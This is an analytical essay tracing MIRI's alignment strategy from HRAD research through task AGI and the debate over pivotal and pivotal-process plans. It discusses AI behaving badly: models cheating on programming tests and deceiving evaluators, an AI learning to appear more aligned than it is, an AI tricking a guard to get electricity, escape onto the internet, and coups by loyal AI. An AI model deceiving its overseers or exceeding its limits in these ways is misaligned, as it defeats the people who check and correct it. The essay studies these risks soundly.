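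Dewey asked which failures a particular HRAD topic would prevent. Soares replied that topics usually didn't match up with failures so simply (quoted in Rice and Manheim, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, 2022). He expected the work to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". For example, he thought a better grasp of counterfactual reasoning should help people understand the first AGI systems in general, which would make it easier to deal with deception or unstable goals. This is reasonable to hope for from basic science, but it is very hard to test, since no single accident would count for or against it.

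### Theorems and understanding

People on both sides often confused two claims about what a pivotal act would require. The first is that the AI itself, or the argument that it is safe, has to rely on particular theorems. The second is that its builders need the understanding they would gain by proving such theorems. Someone could accept the second claim and still expect the finished AI not to use logical induction at all.

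Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the second claim when he explained the institute's interest in decision theory. He wrote that MIRI was not trying to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic", and he said elsewhere that it would be fine for good reasoning to arise by accident in a system that turned out safe and reliable. Evolution, without any theory of probability, produced people who can reason about probabilities. But engineers who worked that way would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to trace a problem to its root cause. Rocket engineers are likewise much better off knowing the law of gravity, even though it is not a design for a rocket.

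Demski gave an example of the kind of confusion MIRI wanted to clear up. A program has to turn left or right, and the grocery shop it is trying to reach is on the right. If it concludes that its code will choose left, it will reason that it could turn right only through a hardware fault. A faulty computer may do other bad things, so turning left looks better. Löb's theorem makes this worse, because the program can prove that it will turn left and then turn left because of the proof. Nobody would design a program to think this way, but preventing it runs into the problem of logical counterfactuals again.

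Yudkowsky came close to rejecting the first claim. In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote, he expected the techniques usable in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and wrote that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

Rice and Manheim divide the arguments for HRAD into four cases, building on a post that Issa Rice wrote in 2020.

| Case | What the research has to provide | Main objection |
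|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insight into how AI could go wrong | The work might also speed up dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agency and reasoning, though not necessarily an exact theory | Other research may clear up the confusion better, and inexact ideas may not reach real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
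| Prediction | A theory that shows roughly how any advanced AI will behave, however people built it | The same, but the theory has to cover every system |

Only the last two cases need an exact theory. The makers of a task AI have one machine to understand, so they could manage with precise specification and would not need to predict every AI that anyone might build. Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who argued for deconfusion, and quote Demski as expecting people to eventually build agents from the ground up. They found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though the researcher John Wentworth, who was working towards such a theory, thought the case for it was true.

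Dewey's complaint about axioms is therefore a stronger objection to precise specification and prediction than to the argument MIRI's staff usually gave. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, criticized deconfusion directly. He thought that an inexact theory can help with the thing it describes but not with something several steps removed, and that HRAD could affect AGI only through machine learning. He saw little use for logical induction in understanding AlphaGo, and expected the same for the first powerful AI systems. Another researcher pointed out that probability theory and game theory had strongly influenced how people built programs like AlphaGo. Shah granted that a successful theory of agency might have a similar influence, but he would be surprised if it came in time.

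All of these cases except incidental utility also assume that alignment would fail without HRAD. If Dewey's alternative or another approach is good enough, MIRI could be right about how confused everyone is but wrong about what to work on.

### What language models show

Companies that ignored HRAD's theorems built today's language models by training very large networks, without a finished theory of logical uncertainty or of how an agent should choose. If a highly capable AI had needed those theorems, these companies should have got stuck. In a discussion of their essay *We are confused about agency*, a researcher in agent foundations suspected that even self-improving AI was possible "with very little theory".

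Soares had expected this, so it does not refute him, but it is disappointing for anyone who hoped that better theory would let a careful project get there first.

The dispute about alignment is now largely about Taylor's fourth step, the claim that reasoning nobody designed comes with an unwanted goal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current large language models "pretty well aligned". If that is right, training on human text and human feedback has so far given models goals much better than random ones. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", although some earlier models cheated on programming tests, deceived people in evaluations or lied a lot. Those faults seem to come more from rewarding the wrong behaviour than from the lack of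 a theory of logical uncertainty.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. One reader objected that companies keep training against the misalignment they can see, so their models will look aligned over time whether or not they are. This is a good reason to distrust rising scores on familiar tests, but it is not evidence that the models are getting worse underneath. The objection would be more useful with a test that could distinguish real alignment from the appearance of it.

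Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call modern AI "grown, not crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* argue that modern AI violates many assumptions people make about human inventions. *Resources for Chapter 11* accompanies their chapter on how companies approach alignment, "An Alchemy, Not a Science". A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle how hard alignment is.

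The optimists think there is still work to do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that a solvable problem still needs people to solve it. It also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks serious investment and international coordination could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, which is still alarming. In September 2026 an OpenAI essay called for "extreme caution" and expressed concern that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast.

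If builders need the understanding MIRI sought, they should keep finding faults they can suppress but not explain, and methods that work on today's models should fail on much stronger ones. Some evidence supports the first prediction, since developers still cannot interpret most of what their models have learned. The second prediction is the one that matters for a pivotal act, and good behaviour in weaker systems cannot show whether it is true.

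Even if builders need understanding, they might learn more by taking trained networks apart than from theorems about ideal agents. *We are confused about agency* argues that people are confused about alignment in particular, and points out that even an agent with a sound theoretical basis tends to become opaque as it runs. On this view, safety requires people to understand one specific agent, much as the engineers of the moon landing had to solve one specific problem. A commenter who wanted a new theory of agency compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when people had many accurate equations about space and time but were still wrong about both.

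## 2017 to 2020: the plan for a minimal aligned AGI

In December 2017, MIRI explained where it thought researchers' understanding would matter most. It started with the goal of a good long-run future and asked what would most likely lead to it. It then asked what would most likely lead to that, and kept working backward until it reached something people could already work on. Theory was part of only this last step, where MIRI hoped it would help researchers choose designs they could understand and align.

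### Backwards from a good future

MIRI wanted humanity to work out what the best possible future would be and then bring it about. It thought people could say very little about that future with confidence, and that anyone who decided in a hurry was likely to get both the goal and its implementation badly wrong. For example, a team with six months to decide might tell a sovereign AI to make people as happy as possible. The team may be wrong that happiness is all that matters, and the AI may have a poor measure of happiness.

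MIRI therefore left the question of values for a stable period, in which people could improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem for AI that acts on its own. This assumes they would use the time well. They would first have to end the acute risk period, since nobody can spend decades on moral questions if a careless project might finish an AGI next year.

Leaving values for later makes the first AI easier to align only if a limited task is easier to specify than human values. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned that assumption in a discussion of *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an essay by Yudkowsky. She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "undesirable side effects" is a short phrase for something very complex. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has a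 formula for what humans want, so an AI would have to learn it from familiar situations while it was still weak, then apply it to unfamiliar ones once it was clever enough to fool the people grading it. He thought this was much harder than training an AI to accept correction. Kosoy agreed that it was tricky but thought people could probably solve it. Neither had tested a method on a powerful AI, so which task is harder remains a matter of judgement.

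MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require some new technology. It thought several technologies could do this but did not name them. Issa Rice guessed that they included brain emulation and intelligence enhancement, and the scheme to upload fifty researchers would fit that guess. MIRI assumed that laws or treaties alone would not be enough, although it later turned to policy and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) describes.

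MIRI also expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. If brain emulation came first, for example, people might not need an AGI for this purpose. MIRI thought that a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough to end the danger. If it took hundreds of very different tasks, the AI would need so many abilities that limiting it would achieve little.

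The AI for this job is a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI thought the developers would need a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety. They would also need a "white-boxed" understanding of their system, which meant knowing which problem each part was working on and how the parts interacted. They would have to be able to state and check every assumption behind their claim that the system was safe. This approach resembles KANSI, but it permits changes to the system as long as the developers can still explain the result.

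Developers could not leave this understanding until the end, because aligning most designs after they were built could take years and use up even a two-year lead. Leading researchers would therefore have to steer towards understandable designs early, and MIRI did theoretical research to help them choose. For example, people who understood logical uncertainty might recognise sooner that they would never be able to explain how a particular design reasoned.

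### What "minimal" meant

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger corrected two misreadings of this account. At least two people had taken it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Bensinger explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. MIRI was trying to clear up its own confusion about which designs people could align, so that AGI developers could choose better ones.

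People who followed MIRI closely still disagree about its intentions. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticises what it describes as MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, instead remembered a strategy of making technical progress, building up a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. The commenter still found it plausible that MIRI leaned more towards building an AI itself during its later years of confidential research. Another comment, *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?*, describes Arbital's articles as at least advising others to think seriously about using aligned AI to take over the world. None of this contradicts Bensinger's account of the 2017 statement, but MIRI's confidentiality makes it hard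 to know what it would have done if its research had succeeded.

"Minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" referred to the system's capabilities. MIRI wanted developers to keep these to a minimum and to over-engineer the system for safety, but the term was also misread to mean that they would do as little safety work as they could get away with. Bensinger argued for limiting capabilities because each extra one is another thing to align and another possible point of failure. These risks add up, much as they do when an AI rewrites itself many times.

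According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, developers should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which is not always the plan that looks least alarming. Persuading every government to sign a treaty requires no strange equipment, but an AI that could do it would have to be extremely good at predicting and influencing people. A behaviorist genie that builds molecular machines might be less dangerous. Arbital also applies the principle to how the AI searches for solutions. Most searches could stay within one subject, such as cell biology. Searches across every subject would be rare, and the operators would have to permit each one and check the result.

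Someone asked Bensinger whether developers with an unsolved safety problem could run their system well below the level of intelligence at which they expected the problem to appear. He replied that they were probably "in a really bad state" if they had to rely much on that with their first AGI. He said they should keep the system from working harder than necessary, but that it should also fail safely if it turned out much stronger than intended.

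Bensinger thought a promising design would not search for solutions to problems that people did not want solved. Suppose the strawberry-copying AI needs more electricity. One design looks for any way to get it, including tricking the night guard. It can't phone him because its makers have blocked its access to the telephone, but if it is cleverer than they expected, it may find another way to reach him. A safer design never looks for ways to trick the guard, so its safety does not depend on the block. Bensinger did not explain how to build such an AI, and Arbital's problem of keeping an AI from learning about minds shows how hard that could be.

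Rice also asked how a minimal aligned AGI differed from a task AGI, and whether developers were supposed to build one and then the other. The most natural reading of MIRI's statement is that they are the same system, called "task" because it carries out limited orders and "minimal" because it can do little beyond them. MIRI had promised to explain more of its strategic thinking, but Bensinger said that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to write anything they were comfortable publishing.

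### An operationally adequate project

MIRI used "operationally adequate" for a project that had the secrecy, leadership, resources and caution to build such a system safely. Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation in *Six Dimensions*, which he wrote in November 2017, though MIRI did not release it until 2022. He described several grades for each dimension, including these standards for an adequate project:

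| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff learn only what their work requires |
| Operational security | Major governments cannot secretly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders support something like CEV in the long run, and until then do not act on every idea that seems good to them |
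| Alignment mindset | A technical leader can invent deep new safety measures and has the authority to impose them |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else |

Secrecy matters so much in this plan because Yudkowsky expected the project to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet align for even a minimal act. During that year, someone who stole the code could remove the safeguards, run the AI at full power and destroy the world. Leaked ideas would also be dangerous, because a rival might then need only a tenth of the project's labour to build an unaligned version.

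The commitment to the common good matters because the danger would remain after the AI had performed its task. Yudkowsky expected the first task AGI to be far too weak to defend itself against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to closely supervise or prohibit other powerful AI. This would give them a veto over brain uploads, intelligence enhancement and any attempt at CEV. MIRI could therefore postpone describing a good future, but not choosing the operators, because they could permanently rule out futures that people might have chosen during the stable period.

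Yudkowsky did not think any project in 2017 was close to meeting these standards. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for adequate resources, but thought it fell short in other respects. He saw an adequate alignment mindset as the hardest requirement, because he doubted that written instructions could replace a person who could notice deep problems before they caused an accident. He wrote that in practice, getting it "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", with Christiano as a possible exception.

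This makes the standard hard for anyone else to apply. Yudkowsky warned that people with only ordinary caution may not recognise the deeper kind. A board that lacked this deeper caution could not easily tell whether it had hired the right person, and secrecy would prevent most outside experts from checking. Dai makes a related objection to the plan he attributes to MIRI, arguing that even if alignment were easy, a small team could not become confident enough that it had found every hidden problem. A rational team would therefore never launch its AI, and any team that did would be reckless. One reply was that everyone already knew the plan was bad, but its defenders thought the alternatives were worse.

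### The odds of the whole chain

As in Taylor's argument for HRAD, a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. MIRI numbered eight stages, from a good long-run future back to the early choice of design, so seven links connect them. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about 21 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since MIRI did not give probabilities. With 90 per cent for each link, the result would be about 48 per cent.

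The links are probably not independent. Suppose the people leading AI development are equally likely to be careful or careless, and each link has a 95 per cent chance of holding if they are careful and 65 per cent if they are careless. Each link alone still has an 80 per cent chance of holding, but the whole chain now has about a 37 per cent chance, because the links tend to hold or fail together.

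Having a lead and having white-box understanding could also work against each other. A project that accepts only changes its staff can explain may develop more slowly and lose its lead. If the two were independent and each 50 per cent likely, a project would have a 25 per cent chance of having both. The chance would be zero if it could get one only by giving up the other.

MIRI was describing the most likely route to a good outcome, assuming one occurs, so a low total would not refute its claim. A route with a 21 per cent chance could still be the best available. A low total would be a reason to keep other routes open, and MIRI agreed that people should put some resources into less likely ones.

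### The turn to undisclosed research

MIRI had already become less open before it published this chain. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its staff said they planned exploratory research that they would keep private until at least late 2017. They also reported that they thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

In the update, Soares rated the progress of MIRI's public research from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave logical uncertainty, together with world-models, a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. He gave error tolerance, the topic closest to corrigibility, a 1 for both years and predicted another 1 for 2017, although it was one of the things a task AGI most clearly needed.

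Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He described the new work in general terms. It had come from ideas that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had developed, and it had three main themes:

- finding a new basis for optimization that could be as widely useful as gradient descent, but more transparent and easier to align;
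- identifying parts of thinking that people could make very transparent;
- running software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously tested that way.

The researchers wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies the objects a program handles. Soares did not disclose the algorithms or other technical details. He reported a solution to the original tiling problem and said a paper would be out soon or "at least, eventually."

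The target was still a limited AI. Soares wrote that some people at MIRI hoped the work might eventually open ways to attack all the basic alignment problems. He explained in a footnote that he meant the problems of getting AGI to perform limited tasks, not those of building a full CEV system. Among other things, he hoped such work might help answer whether people could set an upper limit, without loopholes, on the amount of optimization inside a system. A good answer would help with mild optimization and could make a minimal AGI much easier to build.

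MIRI kept research secret partly because a better understanding of alignment might also make AI more powerful. Soares illustrated this concern with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for an answer, so a user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but does not speed them up. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should widely publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, but that publishing one like probability theory might also help careless developers. MIRI could not easily predict which kind a new idea would be.

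He also thought privacy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He did not expect outsiders to gain much from half-formed ideas either. Most scientists, for example, could skip the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

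Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to attract researchers and donors and to get useful criticism from outsiders. He still expected it to speed up the research considerably.

### The 2020 statement

By December 2019, MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find a practical foundation for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work.

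Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. A mistake in the theory would cast doubt on any later attempt to use it, whereas poor execution would not. Outsiders could not judge between the explanations because MIRI had not published the technical details. Lack of money is not an obvious explanation. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times its 2017 budget, although some of that paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

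MIRI also thought the research was moving too slowly to affect the first AGI systems, given how soon they might arrive. Some staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few people tried to rescue the project. Others moved to different experiments or left.

MIRI had continued to publish some work, though it warned that this work did not represent its research as a whole. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. A task AGI could face that problem if all its hypotheses about what its operators wanted were wrong. MIRI considered both frameworks interesting but did not present either as a replacement for the failed project.

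The failure left the early choice of design as the weakest part of the plan. MIRI had wanted to give AGI developers an alternative to systems they could not understand, but it no longer expected its main attempt to produce one. It was still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so it had no substitute to recommend.

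## 2021 and 2022: how strong the act had to be and who could attempt it

By 2021 MIRI had no design to recommend to AGI developers, but Yudkowsky still thought one of them would have to perform a pivotal act. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the reasons in a written conversation that September, and Yudkowsky set them out again in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that any AI able to stop other projects would be dangerous.

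### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky started from a best case in which only a few projects had AGI at first and chose not to make it strong enough to destroy the world. He thought this period would last between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have AGI for all of them to hold back, so somebody had to remove the danger before then. An agreement among the strongest companies would only delay the problem, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and weaker groups would catch up.

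Yudkowsky thought that building a harmless but very weak system would not stop a careless laboratory from finishing its own AGI six months later. He thought that using a language model to post sound scientific arguments on Twitter would not stop it either.

Yudkowsky also claimed that no weak pivotal act exists. People would need an AI for the act because they cannot stop every dangerous project themselves. Those running the projects are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. The AI must therefore do something that people could not work out how to do, so he thought it could not be safe merely because it was weak. Its builders would have to keep it safe by design, as engineers keep a nuclear reactor from melting down.

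The argument does not cover jobs that people understand fully but cannot complete because they are too big. Human experts can find security flaws in a program, for example, but they cannot inspect all the world's software. A fairly narrow AI might be able to, and nobody has shown that every job of this kind would have too little effect to matter. Yudkowsky's other evidence was that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough that search was, because he had a better act in mind than his usual example but would not say what it was.

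His usual example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He used it only to show roughly how much power an act would need, and said he did not plan to do it. The machines would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to find chips in a complicated open world. He used the example anyway because every act he considered strong enough was politically unacceptable, and this one let him discuss the problem without proposing any of them.

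An AI could not practise such an act the way it might practise chess, failing a million times in training, because people would notice even 1,000 failed attempts to melt GPUs. It would have to learn from safer, cheaper tasks, and both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over to an act it had never tried. Yudkowsky also expected testing to miss some faults, because at some level of ability an AI would learn to look more aligned than it was. If this deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem of superintelligence, about half of those problems would appear only after it had begun.

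He nevertheless used the same low standard for success as Soares, a pivotal task carried out with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that slightly more effort would then probably bring the risk below 5 per cent. He considered the problem solvable, and thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple methods that really work.

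### Whether the AI would have to be an agent

Ngo doubted that an AI had to be so dangerous to be useful. He thought developers might build one that understood the world much better than people do but was far less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue its own goals. Human brains evolved under pressure to survive, with very little pressure to do science. An AI trained to answer questions would face the opposite pressures, so it might reach Einstein's level in physics well before it was any good at taking over the world.

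Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much such abilities have in common. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but could not easily learn to drive blue ones. An AI might refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He argued that the same thinking lets people prove theorems, make stone axes and manipulate each other, and that any training method strong enough to produce one of these abilities would tend to produce the rest. On this view, sometimes called pervasive consequentialism, every hard intellectual task relies on a search for actions that lead to a desired result.

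Ngo and Yudkowsky both used the language model GPT-3 as evidence. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each of many subjects, and GPT-3 turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had predicted. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson. But GPT-3 could also do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic, which Ngo counted against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and that they could learn little from it about an AI that could do something pivotal.

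Mathematics came closest to an exception. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People might then survive by training a shallow system on enormous numbers of proofs, even if it never understood mathematics as deeply as humans do. If proving theorems could save the world in real life, he said, that would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he did not see how it could. He had found the same difficulty with the boxed theorem prover years before.

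Ngo later put the question more usefully by asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do the task would be. A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI will probably do something terrible whatever task it is given, so its behaviour is little evidence about any particular task. Humans took over the world without having proved the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might be able to prove the hypothesis before it could take over the world. Someone objected that the human order might only reflect what people had tried to do, and that humanity might have proved the hypothesis long ago if it had cared about nothing else.

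OpenAI has since reported major mathematical results from its models, so AI has made great progress in mathematics without taking over the world. Ngo expected this, though Yudkowsky had said that his own view ruled out very little. But the progress came from general models, and developers also use such models as agents that write and run code, which fits the comparison with cars fairly well. Ngo's question is still open for harder tasks, and the answer may depend on the task.

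### Comparing the candidates

Ngo suggested having AI do alignment research faster than humans can. He considered this relatively safe, since the AI would be solving intellectual problems rather than acting in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world if people read it. He would rather have an AI design molecular machines than do alignment research, because the research would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He expected the first workable solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects, such as alignment research, that its task did not need.

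Bensinger preferred uploading because thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, instead of destroying property everywhere. One objection was that copying a brain accurately would probably require experiments on human brains, which an early AI might not have access to. Another commenter suggested starting with small pieces of living tissue, then increasingly complex animals, and uploading people last. That would give the developers many chances to find errors but also use up their lead over other projects.

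Enhancing human intelligence might require less advanced technology than uploading. Verification technology, equipment that would let governments check whether anyone is training a forbidden AI, might be less advanced still. Neither would end the danger alone, because enhanced researchers would still be racing other projects, and detecting a violation would achieve nothing unless somebody responded. The comparison below is a rough judgement, since nobody has built any of these technologies.

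| Task | What the AI would have to do | How well people could check it | Effect if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading researchers | Advanced neuroscience, and probably molecular engineering | Partly, through animal tests; small changes in personality would be hard to find | Centuries of thinking in a month, plus close monitoring of rivals |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Difficult biology, but perhaps no new kind of machine | Partly, but slowly, and a change in someone's values might stay hidden | Better researchers, who would still need time |
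| Alignment research | Reason about AI designs, and perhaps about its overseers | Well for questions with a clear score; badly for the rest | Possibly decisive, if other projects adopt the results |
| Verification technology | Ordinary engineering and computer security | Fairly well, since inspectors can try to cheat the equipment | Makes an agreement enforceable, but does not create one |

The tasks that look easiest to check also depend most on other people's cooperation. Verification equipment could be well within reach of a limited AI, but it would not let one project save the world against everyone else's wishes. This suggests a weaker version of Yudkowsky's dilemma, in which a weak AI may be enough if governments are willing to act, but a project that has to act alone needs a much more dangerous one.

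### Critch's objection to planning the act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought people had considered the act itself but not the years a project would spend preparing for it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first AGI project to shut down all the others by force. That project might hack into their computers, destroy their chips with tiny robots, turn the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threaten them until they stopped.

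A project with this plan would need staff who were willing to do such things to other companies. Outside organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would know each other less well and begin to suspect that some colleagues might abandon the plan. Some would leave, and rivals would learn what the project intended. Those rivals would then fear for their property and physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. If the project got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

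Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe project would not be enough if the world let unsafe ones continue. But he did not think the safe project therefore had to stop them itself. A company would probably develop other surprising capabilities well before AGI, and it could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. The outsiders could then help regulate AI. Critch even wanted humanity to have some way to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, but he did not want AGI companies to plan to build it.

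Many people who replied doubted that governments would act. Wentworth pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though people understand plagues and there is no giant economic incentive to continue the experiments. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that ban first, since it should be vastly easier than controlling AI. A commenter on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment*, however, argued that doubt about the size of the risk is the biggest barrier to strict regulation. If so, research that demonstrated a high risk could do a great deal to change governments' minds, much as Critch hoped.

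Wentworth objected more generally that Critch had listed the downsides of one plan without comparing it with the alternative. Critch replied that Wentworth was treating the act as though nothing led up to it and ignoring the harm that intending it would do beforehand. Wentworth saw the point but still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

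Some invented numbers show what they were disagreeing about. Suppose a project that plans a pivotal act has a 6 per cent chance of carrying it out safely. If it does not, the world survives only if regulation and cooperation work, which has probability *b*. The chance of survival is then

0.06 + 0.94·*b*

Suppose cooperation would work 30 per cent of the time without the plan. The plan does more harm than good if the fear it causes reduces *b* below about 25.5 per cent, a fairly small drop. But if cooperation had only a 1 per cent chance without the plan, the plan would be worth it even if it ruined that chance completely. Critch and Wentworth could therefore agree about every cost on Critch's list and still reach opposite conclusions, because they expected different things from governments.

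The unilateral plan also has to cover what happens after the act. One reader asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and could rebuild the factories. The team might have to defeat the world's armies and then govern, which would probably not be a limited task. Wentworth conceded that melting the GPUs would not count as pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release of GPT-5, makes the same criticism of a later variant in which an AI subtly alters the chips so that nobody can train on them. It argues that people had focused too much on hardware and not enough on people and power structures.

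### A process shared between institutions

In June 2022 Critch followed up with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still thought humanity needed a large change of direction, but he wanted many institutions to bring it about in pieces, through what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies might design the devices while various states installed them on their own territory.

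Yudkowsky asked who would control the pulses, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version seemed gentler only because it was vague. His objection is strong against the example but weaker against the general idea, since states already share the work of inspecting nuclear facilities without a world government.

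The technical details were also difficult. A commenter who builds hardware and software systems worked out how to protect the monitors from attack. The computers reading the network traffic could send only short encrypted alerts, in a fixed format, to a central machine with no internet connection. Each would also send a signal perhaps 100 times a second, so that the central machine could detect when an attacker had crashed one. A person would review every alert before anyone acted on it. But nobody could say what traffic from a rogue AI looks like. A system that checked a billion computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. A less sensitive detector would miss more real cases, and frequent updates to improve it would give attackers another way in.

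Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but did not want people to stop discussing pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance that an act would be necessary should want humanity to be prepared for that case. He also distinguished a project that is unlikely to *cause* a disaster from one that makes a disaster less likely overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests led to far more. Similarly, adding institutions to a plan could make each step safer but slow the plan so much that a careless project finished first.

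Another commenter replied that looking for acts also has a drawback, because it leads people to ignore many small changes that could add up. This commenter gave planned pivotal acts about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same. They disagreed largely because they had different expectations about whether AI would improve suddenly. Christiano's reply that no single act needs to be decisive is part of the same dispute.

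### The temptation of having the AI

Arbital's article on task AGI concedes that even a successful act would leave a moral hazard, because its makers would still have a very powerful machine and a lasting temptation to misuse it. The makers of a sovereign would face that temptation mainly while building it, because it would no longer take their orders afterwards.

In one discussion, someone imagined telling the AI to "give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future", with as little disruption to the existing order as possible. The AI might finish this task in a week, but the person who gave the order would keep the power for years and would decide which projects were unsafe. A rival who was perfectly careful but politically inconvenient would have to trust that person's honesty. Dai also worried that honest users might get so much power so quickly that their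 moral judgement could not keep up, or might ask the AI for moral advice and receive arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined deliberate misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The paper argued that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people, letting a very small group take over even an established democracy. It recommended, among other things, checking AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most capable ones. Sharing access would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy that Yudkowsky wanted in 2017.

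### Time pressure inside the project

MIRI wanted the act to give people a long time to decide what they valued. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg questioned whether it would. He argued that even if a limited AI worked perfectly and permanently removed the threat from every rival, the people in charge of it could still have reasons to hurry, because they might lose power to each other.

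His main example is a group of people who keep improving a method of enhancing their intelligence. As a precaution, they try each new version on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane, and lets them work for as long as they like. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign, and a majority can also take away a member's vote if the enhancement has gone wrong. Then the newest and cleverest members realise that the enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes, so they have a reason to persuade everyone to launch a sovereign now, while they can still influence the details.

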